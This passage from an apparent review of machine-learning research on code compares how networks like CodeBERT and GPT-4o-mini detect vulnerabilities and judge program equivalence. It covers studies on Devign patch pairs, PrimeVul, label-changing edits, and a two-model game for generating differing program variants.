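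They trained six networks, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, either on Devign or on the pairs, and tested each on both. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Tested on Devign | Tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

After the usual training on Devign, the networks could not distinguish flawed functions from their patched versions. Eleven kinds of edit that preserve behaviour, such as renaming and adding comments, lowered accuracy on Devign by only 2.5 points on average. A tester who used only those edits would have found the networks slightly unstable and missed the larger problem.

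A score below 50% is odd, because a network that gave both members of every pair the same answer would get exactly half of them right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have called the flawed version safe and the patched version vulnerable in at least 41% of the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that the networks use features unrelated to the flaw, but that alone would produce scores near 50%. One possible cause is that programmers fix some functions more than once. The version after the first fix may then be almost the same as the version before the second, which Devign labels as vulnerable and which the network may have seen in training.

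If that happens often, it also casts doubt on the labels of patched functions, since a patched function may still contain another flaw. The labels of the unpatched functions are uncertain too. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that Devign labels as vulnerable. They found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and couldn't decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If a function was never vulnerable, patching it didn't change the correct label, and a good detector should give both versions the same answer.

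But wrong labels of this kind can't explain the low scores. Suppose 23% of the pairs consist of two safe functions and all other labels are right. A perfect detector would lose one of the two points for each such pair and score about 88%. If the nine undecided functions were also safe, it would score 84%.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark with more careful labels. PrimeVul also contains pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both versions correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. In the strictest settings, even GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. Both studies are older than the reasoning models that did well at predicting outputs, so their results may not hold for current models.

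A patch is also a less precise test than a chosen edit. It may change several lines, including some unrelated to the flaw. Whether the old version was dangerous may also depend on code elsewhere in the project, so a model that fails on a pair may not have had the code it needed to judge.

### Label-changing edits as training examples

A trainer can give an edited input its new label, rather than keeping the original's label as adversarial training would, and train the network on both versions so that it has to learn what separates them. Kaushik and colleagues did this with film reviews and found that classifiers trained on original and rewritten reviews together did almost as well on each kind as classifiers trained on that kind alone.

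Results for code are weaker. Training on pairs of flawed and patched functions raised the networks' average accuracy on such pairs from 43.4% to 59.8%, but they scored 55.9% on Devign, where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. However, Risse and Böhme trained only on the pairs, while the method that worked for reviews added pairs to the ordinary training data.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested whether training a model on some kinds of edit helps it with others. They made pairs of short Python programs by applying either edits that preserve behaviour or edits meant to change it, such as `+` to `-`, `and` to `or`, and `True` to `False`. A model had to say whether the two programs were equivalent. They labelled each pair by the kind of edit and didn't run the programs to check, so a few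 "non-equivalent" pairs may behave identically, as `total` does after some operator changes.

Without further training, seven of the eight prompted language models scored between 34 and 51 on a measure where a random ranking of the pairs would score about 42. The eighth, CodeLlama 13B, scored 70.9. Simple measures of how much text the two programs in a pair share scored 48 to 55.

Maveli and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B further, each time leaving out one kind of edit and testing on it. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and rise with the model's confidence in the right answer:

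| Edit left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an arithmetic operator | 13 to 23 | 2.7 |
| Reverse a comparison | 10 to 26 | 3.2 |
| Swap `and` and `or` | 8 to 12 | 3.8 |
| Turn `for` into `while`, or the reverse | 12.6 | 96.0 |
| Mirror a comparison, as from `a > b` to `b < a` | 21.6 | 91.5 |

The trained model seems to have learned to call nearly any two similar programs equivalent, which is right for the last two rows and wrong for the first three. A different training method gave higher scores on the operator edits, between 17 and 32, but at most 16 on the behaviour-preserving edits. Shu and colleagues' specially trained models were much better at recognising equivalent mutants, but those models had seen the same kinds of edit in training.

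Miceli Barone and colleagues replaced the fixed list of edits with a game between two language models. The first model receives a program and writes a variant, along with an input on which the two programs behave differently. A computer runs both programs to check that they do. The second model sees the two programs and must find such an input itself. In their example, a function for Fibonacci numbers starts with `if n <= 0: return 0`, and the variant has `==` in place of `<=`. For -1, the original returns 0, while the variant keeps calling itself until Python or the time limit stops it.

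Checking each pair this way avoids uncertain labels. Each model trains on the other's output. The first trains to write variants that the second often fails on, and the second trains on the cases it solved.

With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, one round of training raised the second model's success at the game from 88.4% to 91.7% on variants of programs that neither model had trained on. The benefit for other tasks was small or absent. On Devign, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 55.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 54.8% to 55.3% for GPT-4.1-nano, or about 10 and 14 more correct answers in a test set of about 2,700 functions. Miceli Barone and colleagues call such gains "small but consistent", but they could be due to chance, and all four scores are close to what a model would get by giving the same answer for every function.

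On the test with exchanged Python names, GPT-4o-mini improved from 1.65% to 5.35%, still far below chance. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 2.80% to 2.50%, and from 14.35% to 10.05% when it reasoned in steps. An earlier version of GPT-4.1-nano had reached 7.40% without such reasoning, even though a fault in the checking program had let pairs that didn't really differ into its training data. This higher score with worse data suggests that differences of a few points on this test are weak evidence of training quality.

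The experiment also doesn't compare the game with simpler edits, such as random operator swaps checked by running the programs, so it can't show whether the game itself adds anything. A 2026 study by Poon and Miceli Barone added pairs that a computer had proved equivalent. According to Miceli Barone and colleagues, those pairs accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, while the behaviour-changing pairs helped mainly by adding training data.
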